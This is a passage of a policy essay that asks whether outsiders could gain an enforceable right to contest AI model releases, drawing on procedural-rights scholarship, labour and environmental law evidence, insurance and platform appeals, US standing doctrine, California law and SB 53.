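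Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks, which creates some of the same conditions. If a developer also owed outsiders a hearing, it could open an appeals office, hire courteous staff and publish its response times. A judge might be impressed by this record even if the office had never changed a release.

Edelman did not claim that all such measures are empty. People who run a complaints office may take the job seriously and argue for changes inside the company. A judge could also check how often objections led to a new safeguard or a delay, rather than rely on the paperwork. A low number could mean that the process was a sham or that the objections were weak, and the judge could read some of the rejected ones to find out which.

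### Procedure as a brake

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has almost the opposite worry. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) argues that procedural rights change many government decisions, often for the worse. An American agency that wants to make an important rule usually has to publish a proposal, answer comments, get White House approval and defend the rule in court. Each step takes staff time, and the delay gives opponents a chance to lobby against the rule or wait for the next election.

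About one in three court challenges to an agency's action succeeds. Agencies know this, so they sometimes weaken a rule or abandon it before anyone sues. Seventeen years after the Supreme Court first found defects in the rules on which waters the Clean Water Act protects, federal officials had still not replaced them. Each new attempt led to more lawsuits.

Bagley also doubted that procedures open to everyone protect the public from powerful interests. Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but writing a useful comment takes time and expertise. He cited a study of 90 federal air-pollution rules in which industry submitted 81% of the comments and public-interest groups 4%. Companies can send hundreds of pages of technical material. The agency has to answer it in case a judge later considers it important, and smaller groups have to read it.

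Bagley's argument has been influential among liberals who want government to get more done, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Other legal scholars are less convinced that procedure favours one side. Bagley quotes Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who point out that agencies must also justify getting rid of rules. In the early years of the first Trump administration, courts repeatedly stopped agencies from suspending Obama-era rules without following the proper steps. Jason and Susan Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies kept issuing them fairly quickly. Bagley replied that routine rules dominate this count, which makes it a poor measure of how strong the rules were. An agency afraid of lawsuits might issue many weak rules instead of a few strict ones. The count is useful evidence against a general standstill,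 but it doesn't show whether the most important rules suffered.

A right to contest model releases would slow down the company that wants to release the model. In most of Bagley's examples, procedure instead slows down a government that wants to restrain companies. The campaign group might therefore welcome the delay that Bagley complains about.

The delay could still do harm, because a new model might help doctors or fix a security weakness in the old one. If the right covered every deployment decision, customers could use it to stop a developer from withdrawing a dangerous model or adding a safeguard they disliked. Rival developers would probably bring the best lawyers and technical experts. Bagley's original concern would apply again if a legislature gave a regulator the job of approving releases, because developers could then challenge its refusals in court.

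### Using a right to organise

Winning in court may also achieve little if nobody enforces the ruling. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that American courts rarely produce major social change by themselves. The Supreme Court declared segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954, but ten years later hardly any black children in the South went to school with white children. That changed quickly only after Congress and federal officials began using funding and penalties to enforce desegregation. *The Law and Society Reader II* notes that scholars still dispute Rosenberg's wider claim.

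Michael McCann, another political scientist, studied how activists use a lawsuit while it is still under way. His book *Rights at Work* (1994) followed American campaigns to raise pay in jobs mostly done by women. Judges eventually turned against the activists' main legal theory, but McCann found that the lawsuits had helped them recruit supporters, attract publicity and persuade employers to negotiate. Rosenberg and McCann can both be right, because a lawsuit can help activists win a reform that the court itself may be unable to carry out.

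In *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs argued that legislators should give people more direct help to organise. They drew on the successes and failures of labour law to suggest how tenants, debtors and people on welfare could build lasting organisations. For example, legislators might protect members from retaliation or help an organisation secure a steady income. In this approach, a right to be heard is valuable partly because it gives people a reason to join together.

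Galanter had reached a similar view in 1974. He thought reformers had plenty of rules but few organisations that could plan for the long term. He quoted a lawyer for welfare recipients in New York, who said that a welfare department could avoid a ruling by settling a single test case, but if it had to settle a thousand, it had in effect changed its policy. The lawyer's clients had also begun to take part in writing the rules.

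Tenants in the same building can meet in the hallway and withhold rent from their landlord. Organising is much harder for people worried about AI models. Those who might suffer from a cyberattack on a hospital live all over the world, and most would gain very little from working on the problem. Galanter drew on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that large groups find it harder to act together because each member gains so little from the effort. Large groups often depend on organisations that already exist for another purpose, such as trade unions that lobby for consumers. Hospital associations, nurses' unions and insurers might therefore make better use of a right to contest releases than a new group that claimed to represent everyone.

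### What an objection costs the developer

A simple model can bring several of these arguments together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the scholars above proposed it. Suppose a developer plans to release a model and outsiders want it to change course, perhaps by waiting or adding a safeguard. The developer will change course if

q × s × (w × R + c) > V

V is how much the developer gains by going ahead as planned. The chance that outsiders learn of the release in time is q, and the chance that they can then sue is s, which depends on standing and money. If they sue, w is their chance of winning and R is what the remedy would cost the developer. The developer also pays c, the cost of delay and legal process, whoever wins. V, R and c are in millions of dollars.

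Suppose V is $50 million, R is $100 million and the outsiders have a 30% chance of winning if they sue. They have a 50% chance of finding out in time and a 20% chance of being able to sue, and the process would cost the developer $10 million. The threat's expected cost to the developer is then 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.3 × 100 + 10), or $4 million. The developer stands to gain $50 million, so it goes ahead. Even if the outsiders were certain to win any case they brought, the expected cost would be only $11 million.

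Now suppose the law guarantees early notice, so q is 1. Funding and easier standing raise s to 0.8. The law also pauses the release automatically when someone sues, which raises c to 60. The threat is now worth $72 million and the developer changes course, although the outsiders' case is no stronger.

| What outsiders have | q | s | c | Value of threat | Chance of winning needed to change the decision |
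|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | No chance is high enough |
| Automatic pause only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | 9 | No chance is high enough |
| Early notice and funded standing | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 32 | More than 52.5% |
| All three | 1 | 0.8 | 60 | 72 | More than 2.5% |

Of the $72 million, $48 million comes from delay and legal process, and $24 million comes from the chance that the developer will lose. As the last column shows, with early notice and funding but no pause, the developer changes course only if the outsiders have a slightly better than even chance of winning. Adding an automatic pause lowers the required chance to 3%. A law with all three provisions would stop dangerous releases, but it would also stop many that a judge would have allowed. A legislature could avoid some of those unnecessary stops by making a pause depend on an early look at the evidence.

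The weak rights in the first row may still have some effect. A developer facing a $4 million threat would not give up a release worth $50 million, but it might pay for $3 million of extra testing if that ended the dispute. This is the kind of private bargain Mnookin and Kornhauser described. It would produce no court ruling, so anyone who counted only lawsuits would miss it.

In the model, the developer cares only about average costs. A real company might worry much more about a 1% chance of losing $5 billion than about a guaranteed loss of $50 million, although the averages are the same. Outsiders in the model also sue whenever they can. In reality, a small group might back down if a lawsuit would use up its whole budget, and a developer that knew this could ignore the threat.

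Reputation, regulators and politics are missing too. An alarming test result could drive away customers without a lawsuit, or persuade a regulator to investigate. But a judge might be less willing to stop a model that a regulator had already approved. A developer that kept facing $72 million threats would also have a strong reason to lobby for the law's repeal. Galanter expected repeat players to try to change the rules in this way.

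The formula covers one release at a time, so its largest omission is organising. A group that loses its first case may come out of it with more members, a better expert and a reporter willing to cover it. It would then be more likely to hear about the next release early and to be able to afford a lawsuit, which would raise q and s without any change in the law. If it also won over some of the developer's large customers, a release over its objections would be worth less to the developer, which would lower V.

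## Have such rights changed outcomes in other fields?

Union elections in American workplaces provide an unusually clean test of a right to be heard, because a single vote can decide whether workers have it. An employer must bargain in good faith with a union that wins more than half the votes cast in a secret ballot, but usually has no such duty if the union falls one vote short. Economists have used these elections, and a German law with a similarly sharp cut-off, to measure what such rights achieve. Evidence from regulation, insurance and social media is harder to interpret because people there choose when to use their rights, but it covers situations closer to that of an outsider contesting a model release.

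### One vote either way

Comparing unionised workplaces with others can mislead, because unions may organise at profitable companies that would have paid well anyway, or at badly run ones where workers are angry. But workplaces where the union won by one vote are probably similar in almost every other way to those where it lost by one vote. If wages later differ between these two groups, the legal duty to bargain is the likely reason.

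DiNardo and Lee (2004), in *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers*, made this comparison with 27,560 elections held between 1984 and 1999. They first checked whether narrow wins had a lasting effect. About 90% of the unions that narrowly won still had legal recognition three years later, and few of those that narrowly lost ever gained it. Employers and unions must notify a federal mediation service before a contract expires, so its files roughly show which workplaces had one. The files contained notices for about 35% of the workplaces where unions had narrowly won and 15% of those where they had narrowly lost. Some of the 15% were matching errors, or contracts with a different union at the same site.

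The right to bargain had close to zero effect on wages in census records for about 5,600 factories, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of 2% for up to seven years after the election. The effects on working hours, output and productivity were also small and statistically insignificant. A union win lowered a workplace's chance of surviving by only one or two percentage points, although employers often warn before a vote that a union will force them to close.

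These results might miss a benefit that reaches workers without a union. An employer that fears a union may raise wages to keep it out, just as divorcing couples settle based on what they expect a judge would decide. Workers would then gain whether the union won or lost, and comparing the two groups would show no difference. DiNardo and Lee therefore compared wages before and after the vote at factories where the union had lost. Wages rose by between 0% and 2%, which could have been chance, and the data ruled out a 3% rise three years later. This test would still miss employers who had raised wages long before anyone called an election.

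The 2% ceiling is an average over all workplaces where the union narrowly won, many of which have no contract on record. If the whole gain had gone to the extra 20 in every 100 workplaces with a contract on file, wages there could have risen by up to about 10% while the average stayed within 2%. The true limit is probably lower, because the federal files miss many contracts. A contract may still be worth a good deal to the workers who get one. But a legislature can only grant the right to bargain, so the average over everyone who receives that right is the better guide to what the law achieves.

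DiNardo and Lee suggested reasons why the right was worth so little in this period. Employers had become more willing to replace strikers, especially after President Reagan replaced striking air traffic controllers. A company that illegally fired a union's organisers usually only had to rehire them and pay their lost wages. The newly formed unions in the sample were also often weak, and older unions with more support may have achieved more. The wage results cover only manufacturing, and average wages don't reflect other things workers want from a union, such as job security and a fair way to handle grievances.

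Investors' behaviour suggests that the effect of union rights depends partly on how many workers support the union. In *Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms*, Lee and Mas matched union elections from 1961 to 1999 with share prices. On average, a union win cost shareholders the equivalent of at least $40,500 per unionised worker, but close to nothing when the union barely won. Every winning union had the same legal right, so the right alone cannot explain the difference. Unions with large majorities may have been better able to threaten a strike, but they may also have organised at different kinds of companies. The shareholders' losses were not necessarily gains for workers.

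The narrow union wins are more relevant to a campaign group that objects to a new model, because the group would probably start with a new right, few members and no history of winning anything from the developer.

### Waiting for a first contract

A new union often waits more than a year for its first contract. The average was 463 days in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the 'First Contract' Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). That average had hardly changed since Bloomberg Law's *Now It Takes 465 Days to Sign a Union's First Contract* (2022), which used 391 contracts signed since 2005. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg quotes a figure of 461 days, based on 553 first contracts between 2005 and 2025.

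These averages leave out unions without a contract, so they make the right look more effective than it is. Starbucks workers in Buffalo unionised in late 2021 and Amazon warehouse workers on Staten Island in the spring of 2022. Texas Public Radio's *House approves labor-friendly bill with support from 20 Republicans* (2026) reported that neither group had a contract in June 2026. A fact sheet from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, cites a study in which 43% of new unions still had no contract after two years. Complete figures do not exist because nobody has to tell the government when they ratify a private-sector contract, as Bloomberg Law's *How Long Does It Take Unions to Reach First Contracts?* (2021) explained.

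People disagree about how much of the wait is deliberate. Reason's *The House Just Passed a 'Pro-Worker' Bill That Takes Power Away* (2026) objects that the average does not separate stalling from ordinary bargaining. A contract can run to hundreds of pages and last for years, so some delay is reasonable. The study cited by the Economic Policy Institute linked long delays to illegal conduct by employers and concluded that employers undermine bargaining. The link does not prove that the illegal conduct caused the delays, since the employers most willing to break the law may also be the furthest from agreeing. But because the law sets no deadline, an employer that wants to stall faces little legal risk.

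On 9 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, that would require an employer to start talks within 10 days of a new union's request. If the two sides had not agreed after 90 days, a federal mediator could spend 30 days trying to help. If that failed, a panel of three arbitrators would write a contract that bound both sides for two years. The panel would consider the employer's finances, the workers' cost of living and what similar companies pay. In *H. K. Porter*, the Supreme Court denied the labour board the power to impose contract terms. The bill would give that power to outside arbitrators for first contracts.

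The House passed the bill by 230 votes to 193, with 20 Republicans in favour, and sent it to the Senate. Nearly 400 business organisations opposed it, partly because it would force terms on employers without their consent, according to National Law Review's *U.S. House Passes Bill That Aims to Speed Up Collective Bargaining* (2026). Workers would also lose their usual vote on whether to accept their first contract. This drawback of arbitration might also affect a campaign group, because an arbitrator could approve a release on terms that the group's members would have rejected.

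The delays matter more for AI than for most workplaces. A contract signed after 463 days still covers the workers' future wages. If outsiders and a developer negotiated over a model for that long, customers would probably have moved to a newer one before the talks ended.

### Seats on the board

German workers can take part in a company's decisions before it makes them. Large German companies have a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the top executives, sets their pay and approves major investments. Until 1994, German stock corporations of any size normally had to give workers at least a third of the board's seats. Workers elect their representatives, who have the same rights and information as the other directors.

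In 1994 the German parliament dropped this requirement for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees. As part of a last-minute compromise, existing corporations had to keep their worker directors. A company registered on 9 August 1994 therefore had to keep them permanently, while a similar company registered a day later was exempt unless it grew past 500 employees.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after. It found no sign that owners had delayed registering their companies to avoid worker directors. It also used limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to separate the effect of the law from that of a company's age.

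Worker directors made little difference to pay. After adjusting for the kinds of workers each company employed, the researchers estimated that companies with worker directors paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more. None of these estimates was clearly different from zero, and the main comparison ruled out an effect above 4%. Workers did not get a larger share of the company's income, and pay within companies was no more equal. When a company became more productive, its workers' wages rose by about the same amount whether or not it had worker directors.

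The directors did not harm the companies either. Companies with worker directors had more buildings and equipment, and each worker produced between 2% and 8% more, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim part of the return. The German evidence gives little support to a developer's reasonable fear that outside representatives would make it slower or less efficient, at least when the representatives work for the company and hold a minority of seats.

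Other countries have had similar results. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) summarises research on Finland, which in 1991 gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose by more. France introduced worker directors at large companies in 2015, with similar results, even though French employers and unions are much more hostile to each other. Across ten major European reforms, national wages and growth did not change significantly, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out moderate effects.

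Jäger and Schoefer gave three reasons for these small effects. Worker directors are almost always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European managers already listened to their workers informally. Unions and labour laws had also dealt with many of the problems worker directors might have raised.

Only the first of these reasons applies well to AI. A developer could outvote a few public representatives as easily as German shareholders can outvote workers. But most outsiders have no informal say over model releases, and few laws protect their interests. A seat on a developer's board could therefore add more for them than it did for German workers.

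A larger share of seats might also achieve more. In 1951 West Germany gave workers half the supervisory board seats at large coal, iron and steel companies. Jäger and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar that estimated this raised wages by 6%. Svejnar compared whole industries, and coal and steel may have differed from the others for many reasons, so his estimate is much less reliable than the one from 1994. It still fits the idea that workers gain more when the other directors cannot easily overrule them.

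Companies seem to regard compulsory worker directors as a minor burden. Jäger and Schoefer reported that European companies do not keep their workforces just below the size at which worker directors become compulsory. American employers' campaign against the Faster Labor Contracts Act suggests that they expect binding arbitration to be much more burdensome. The countries are very different, but AI developers would probably also find an advisory seat less burdensome than an arbitrator.

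### The same duty, with millions of members

The strongest evidence that bargaining rights can change outcomes comes from the 1930s and 1940s. Until recently, economists knew little about individual union members in that period, because the American government's main labour survey did not ask about union membership until 1973. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Farber, Herbst and colleagues found that the polling company Gallup had asked about it since 1937. They combined more than 500 surveys, mostly Gallup polls, which together contain about 980,000 responses.

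Households with a union member had incomes 10% to 20% higher than similar households without one, and this gap barely changed in eighty years. It was larger for less educated and non-white households, which joined unions in large numbers between the 1940s and the 1960s. Researchers estimated what incomes would have been if union households had earned the same as similar non-union ones. By this measure, unions account for just under a quarter of the fall in household inequality between 1936 and 1968, and their decline accounts for about a tenth of the later rise.

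This calculation assumes that union households would otherwise have earned the same as non-union households of the same race, age, education and state. If unions formed at companies that already paid well, it overstates the unions' effect. It also leaves out any effect on workers outside the unions, who might gain if their employers matched union wages.

Farber and colleagues therefore looked for an outside cause of union growth. The 1935 labour Act had made unions easier to form. During the Second World War, a new federal agency, the National War Labor Board, promoted unions at companies with defence contracts. The share of households with a union member roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945. These policies affected some states more than others, mainly because of the states' existing industries. In the most affected states, union membership rose permanently and inequality fell. The Korean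 War also brought defence contracts, but the government did not use them to promote unions, and those contracts had neither effect.

By contrast, unions that narrowly won elections in the 1980s and 1990s gained almost nothing, despite using largely the same duty to bargain. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Farber and colleagues compared households, while DiNardo and Lee measured how much more an employer pays after its workers unionise. But conditions had also changed. In the 1940s, unions were growing quickly and the government, which was buying weapons from many of their employers, wanted them to succeed. By the 1980s, membership was falling and employers were replacing strikers.

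In the 1940s, the legal right to bargain coincided with the war and mass union membership, so we cannot isolate its effect. The historical evidence shows that such a right can be part of a large shift in power, but not that the right would have been enough on its own. A law that let outsiders contest model releases would take effect in conditions more like those of the 1980s, unless a government also used its contracts with developers to support those outsiders.

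### The teachers who got their class sizes back

In 2002 British Columbia passed a law that deleted class-size limits and minimum numbers of specialist staff, such as librarians, from its teachers' contract. The law also barred the teachers' union from bargaining over these subjects again. The union sued, and in 2011 a trial judge applied the *Health Services* ruling, struck down the law and gave the province a year to respond.

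The province held talks with the union and then passed almost the same law. The judge struck that down too, in 2014. A year later, British Columbia's appeal court sided with the province, mainly because it thought the talks had been adequate. On 10 November 2016, the day of the hearing, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the teachers by seven votes to two in *British Columbia Teachers' Federation v. British Columbia*, adopting the reasons of the one appeal judge who had dissented.

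The old terms came back into force, and the province and the union had to agree on how to apply them. In their March 2017 settlement, the province agreed to pay for smaller classes and more specialist staff. Reports at the time put the cost at up to about C$330 million a year and the number of extra teaching posts at about 2,600.

A right to a process therefore changed both staffing and money, although the court never decided how large a class should be. It didn't have to, because the teachers had already won class-size limits in earlier bargaining, and striking down the law restored them. A campaign group usually has no earlier agreement with a developer for a court to restore. If a court ruled that the developer had ignored the group's objections, the developer might only have to consider them again.

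Outsiders could give a court something to restore by getting developers to make specific promises. If a developer had agreed to test every model for attacks on hospitals and then dropped the test without consulting anyone, a judge could order it to bring the test back. Developers could still refuse to make such promises.

The teachers also had a union with tens of thousands of members, which could pay for lawyers year after year and keep bargaining while the case went on. Even so, a child who started school in 2002 would have finished before the Supreme Court ruled. This is a single case, and it is well known because the teachers won, so it shows that a right to a process can produce a large result, but not how often it does.

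### Comments and environmental lawsuits

American government agencies have to consider public comments on most proposed rules. Susan and Jason Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes that four agencies made to more than 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. The agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that businesses wanted, while other commenters had no clear influence. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of commenters.

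The comments may not have caused all of these changes, because companies also meet officials privately and their written comments may repeat what they said in those meetings. The study also left out the largest and most controversial rules, on which campaign groups may work hardest. Even so, it supports Bagley's doubts about procedures open to anyone.

American environmental law adds a right to sue. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The Act does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. Opponents who think the study is inadequate can sue, but if they win, the agency can usually improve the study and approve the project again.

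Outsiders who challenge US agencies in court under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) usually lose. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster approval of energy projects, covers 387 appeal court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. On average, the appeal ended 4.2 years after the agency published its environmental study. Campaign groups and other nonprofits brought 72% of the cases, and about a third came from just ten organisations.

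These numbers cover only the lawsuits that went furthest, not cases that settled or ended in the trial court, or projects that developers changed or abandoned because they expected a lawsuit. The 4.2 years also include time before anyone sued, and work on some projects continued during the case. The review therefore cannot show how much delay the lawsuits caused, or whether they improved any projects. It shows that opponents can keep a decision in doubt for years while losing most of their cases, which is why critics of the Act consider the law a tool for obstruction.

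The Supreme Court made these cases harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator approved the plan in 2021 after a review of more than 3,600 pages. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 an appeal court ruled that the regulator should have looked more closely at the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

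All eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, stressed that the Act is purely procedural and told judges to defer to agencies on how detailed a study should be and how far beyond the project it should extend. He added that a flaw in the study is not enough to cancel an approval unless the agency might have decided differently without the flaw. Justice Sotomayor and two others reached the same result on the narrower ground that the regulator did not have to study harms it had no power to prevent.

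Kavanaugh's approach would make a right to contest model releases much weaker. A developer could admit that it had skipped a test and still release the model by persuading the judge that the result would not have changed the developer's decision. A campaign group would find this hard to disprove, since nobody would have run the test. A legislature could avoid this by making the developer prove that the missing test did not matter.

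### Appeals that few people make

Some rights cost little to use and can produce a binding result, yet hardly anyone uses them. American health insurers must let customers appeal a refusal to pay a claim. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), by the health policy research group KFF, found that insurers refused about a fifth of claims under plans sold through the federal marketplace, and that customers appealed fewer than 1% of the refusals. The insurers changed their decision in 44% of these appeals, so appeals to the insurer reversed fewer than one refusal in 200.

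The results were different for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance for older people. According to KFF, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of its insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Of those appeals, 81.7% succeeded at least in part, so about one refusal in ten was fully or partly reversed.

Differences between the two schemes could explain the gap. A patient waiting for an operation has a stronger reason to appeal than one arguing over a bill, and a doctor may do the paperwork. A Medicare Advantage insurer that rejects an appeal over treatment must also send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. The marketplace figures include many refusals over missing information or duplicate bills, which may not be worth appealing. People probably appeal when they have a good case, so the high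 success rate in Medicare Advantage doesn't show that most of its refusals were wrong.

Social media companies have built appeal systems on a much larger scale. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post. Meta pays for the Board through a trust but has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. The Board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta may reject them.

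In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board received about 400,000 appeals and published just over 50 decisions, most of which overturned Meta's original decision. The Board chooses its own cases, so this is weak evidence of how often Meta makes mistakes. In many cases Meta changed its mind once the Board selected a post, before any ruling. Meta's staff had apparently not looked closely at these posts until the Board was about to review them. A campaign group might get the same benefit from an outside reviewer who asked an AI developer to explain a release, even if the reviewer rarely overruled the developer.

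The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with platforms to a certified, independent body of their choice. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform normally pays the fee. The platform must deal with the body in good faith but does not have to accept its decision. European users can therefore get a review more easily than people who appeal to Meta's Board, but the reviewer has less power.

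Each of these appeals concerns one person's bill, treatment or post, and the company can give way without changing how it handles anyone else's. A model release affects everybody at once, so a developer would resist a single objection much more strongly than an insurer resists paying for one scan.

### Which differences can explain the results?

The cases differ in what people can win, what it costs them to try, how quickly they get an answer and who supports them.

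| Right | What a win brings | Cost to the user | When it applies | Organised backing | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining after a narrow union win | Talks, with no duty to agree | High | Before a contract, with no deadline | New and often weak union | Wage gain of 2% ruled out |
| German worker directors | A minority of votes | Low | Before major decisions | Often a union and works council | Pay effect above 4% ruled out |
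| British Columbia teachers' lawsuit | Return of earlier contract terms | Very high | 14 years after the law passed | Large, established union | More staff and smaller classes |
| Environmental review lawsuit | Usually a new study | High | After approval | Experienced campaign groups in many cases | Agencies win about 80% of appeals |
| Marketplace insurance appeal | Payment of the claim | Low | After refusal | Usually none | Fewer than 1% of refusals appealed |
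| Medicare Advantage appeal | Approval of treatment | Low | Usually before treatment | Often a doctor | About one refusal in ten reversed |

The best-supported finding is that a right is weak when it leaves the final decision with the company. The union elections and the German reform both come close to an experiment, and in both cases workers gained little or no extra pay. The results from Finland and France are similar. Most of this evidence is about wages, which employers have a clear reason to keep down. A developer might agree more readily to a cheap safety test that its own staff already wanted.

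Strong organisation probably helps, but the evidence is less certain. Unions that won by large majorities cost shareholders more than those that barely won, and the unions of the 1940s had far more members and government support than those of the 1980s. The teachers would also have struggled to keep their case going without a large union. But strong organisations tend to form where people already have some power, so these cases can't show how much difference organisation made by itself.

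The effect of a binding remedy is also hard to isolate. The teachers won one and gained a great deal, but they had their old contract to return to. Insurance customers can win one too, but most never ask for it. A remedy therefore seems to depend on someone with the time and money to pursue it, such as a union or a patient's doctor. Lower fees are unlikely to be enough, because few marketplace customers use an appeal that is already free.

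Timing is the difference that matters most for a model release, but these cases provide the least evidence about it. German worker directors take part before decisions are made but have little effect on pay, so an early hearing does not guarantee influence. Environmental lawsuits can leave a project in doubt for years, but their win rates do not show how many projects changed as a result. To measure the effect of a pause, researchers would need to compare similar decisions where some objections paused the process and others did not. The closest comparison here is between the two kinds of insurance appeal, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

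## What can outsiders do in American courts today?

To get an American court to stop a model release, an outsider must show that the release breaks a law and that they have the right to sue over it. No general law requires developers to consult anyone before a release, because the rules that require public agencies to hear from the public don't apply to private companies. Since 1992, the Supreme Court has also made it harder to sue in federal court over a danger that many people share.

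### Whose injury counts in federal court?

The Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". Judges take this to mean that a plaintiff needs standing. She must have a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and that a ruling in her favour is likely to help remedy.

The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Federal agencies had to consult wildlife officials before funding projects that might harm endangered species, but the government had decided this duty did not cover projects abroad. An environmental group sued on behalf of two members who had visited threatened habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return "some day", but had no travel plans. The Supreme Court held that they therefore had no injury. Congress had authorised "any person" to sue over breaches of the law, but Justice Scalia's majority opinion held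 that Congress could not turn everyone's shared interest in lawful government into a personal right to sue.

In footnote 7 of his opinion, Scalia relaxed the rules for people who claim a procedural right on how soon the harm must come and how likely a court order must be to prevent it. His example was someone living next to the site of a planned dam. If the agency skips a required environmental study, she can sue without proving that the study would have changed the agency's mind, even if the dam is years from completion. She still needs something of her own at stake, so someone living at the other end of the country can't sue.

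No one is as obviously exposed to a frontier model as a neighbour is to a dam. If Congress required developers to hear objections before a release and one refused, a hospital running software that the model could attack might resemble the dam's neighbour. But thousands of other hospitals would be in the same position, and a judge might ask why anyone would attack this one. The campaign group from the earlier example would find it even harder to show that the release threatened it in particular.

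*Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) concerned a right much like the one the campaign group wants. The U.S. Forest Service had stopped offering notice, comment and appeals on small timber sales and fire-recovery projects. Environmental groups sued, and one of their members regularly visited an affected site, but the parties settled their dispute over that site. No other member could name a site he firmly planned to visit. The Court held 5–4 that losing a chance to comment is not an injury unless it threatens some concrete interest. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the projects were almost certain to affect some of the groups' hundreds of thousands of members, but the majority required the groups to name one who would be harmed. A group arguing that a model will probably harm some of its members, without knowing which, would face the same objection.

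Congress cannot solve this problem simply by creating a new right. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, even though the same statute protected them, because the company had not sent their misleading files to anyone. A risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if it is substantial and imminent enough. Seeking an injunction is more promising for someone who objects before a release, but she would still have to show that the danger threatened her personally.

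The unanimous ruling in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is probably the worst precedent for campaign groups. Doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decision to relax its rules on the drug mifepristone. They neither took nor prescribed the drug, and the Court ruled that their predictions of eventual injury from other people's use were too speculative. The associations also claimed injury because they had spent money on research and campaigning against the decision, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". A group that fears strangers will use an AI model to harm other strangers would have a similarly indirect claim.

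### California's rules

State courts do not have to follow the federal test for standing. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, pointed out that people whose claims federal courts won't hear could sue in state court instead. California's rules matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Until 2004 anyone could sue under it for the public's benefit, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limited private lawsuits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice. These plaintiffs can seek an injunction and the return of what they lost, but not damages or penalties.

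In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation may have standing to sue if it diverts staff from other work to deal with a threat to its mission. The California Medical Association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to a policy of the insurer Aetna that it thought harmed doctors and patients, and the court held that this could count as lost money or property. Time spent preparing a lawsuit would not have counted. Less than a year later, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the mifepristone case, so a campaign group may now have standing in California's state courts but not in federal court.

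California is stricter about public nuisance, which means interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Officials can sue on the public's behalf. A private person can sue only if the nuisance injures her in a way that other people do not share. A hospital whose computers had failed might qualify, but a resident with the same fears as everyone else would not.

The San Francisco lawsuit by Public Citizen and three other nonprofits will test both rules. If the nonprofits diverted staff from other projects to deal with new models, they have a reasonable argument for standing under the Unfair Competition Law. Their nuisance claim looks weaker because the danger they describe threatens everybody. The companies could try to move the case to federal court, but they would have to show that the nonprofits met the stricter federal test for standing, which would hurt their own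 defense.

Even with standing, the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that training and releasing models is unlawful or unfair. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would force them to do a regulator's job, and deciding whether five companies may develop new models comes close to that. The nonprofits might do better to ask for a narrower order, such as one that bars a company from releasing a model before it has finished the tests it promised.

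### What SB 53 requires and who enforces it

SB 53 comes closer than any of these laws to regulating deployment decisions, but only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under it. A large developer must publish transparency reports, follow its own safety framework, review that framework at least once a year, and publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty for a breach is up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The Act does not require a developer to hold back a model, even if the developer's own assessment is alarming.

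The definitions make these duties narrower than they first appear. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hospital attack may therefore fall outside the definition, however many patients die, if the unskilled attackers whom the campaign group fears direct it themselves.

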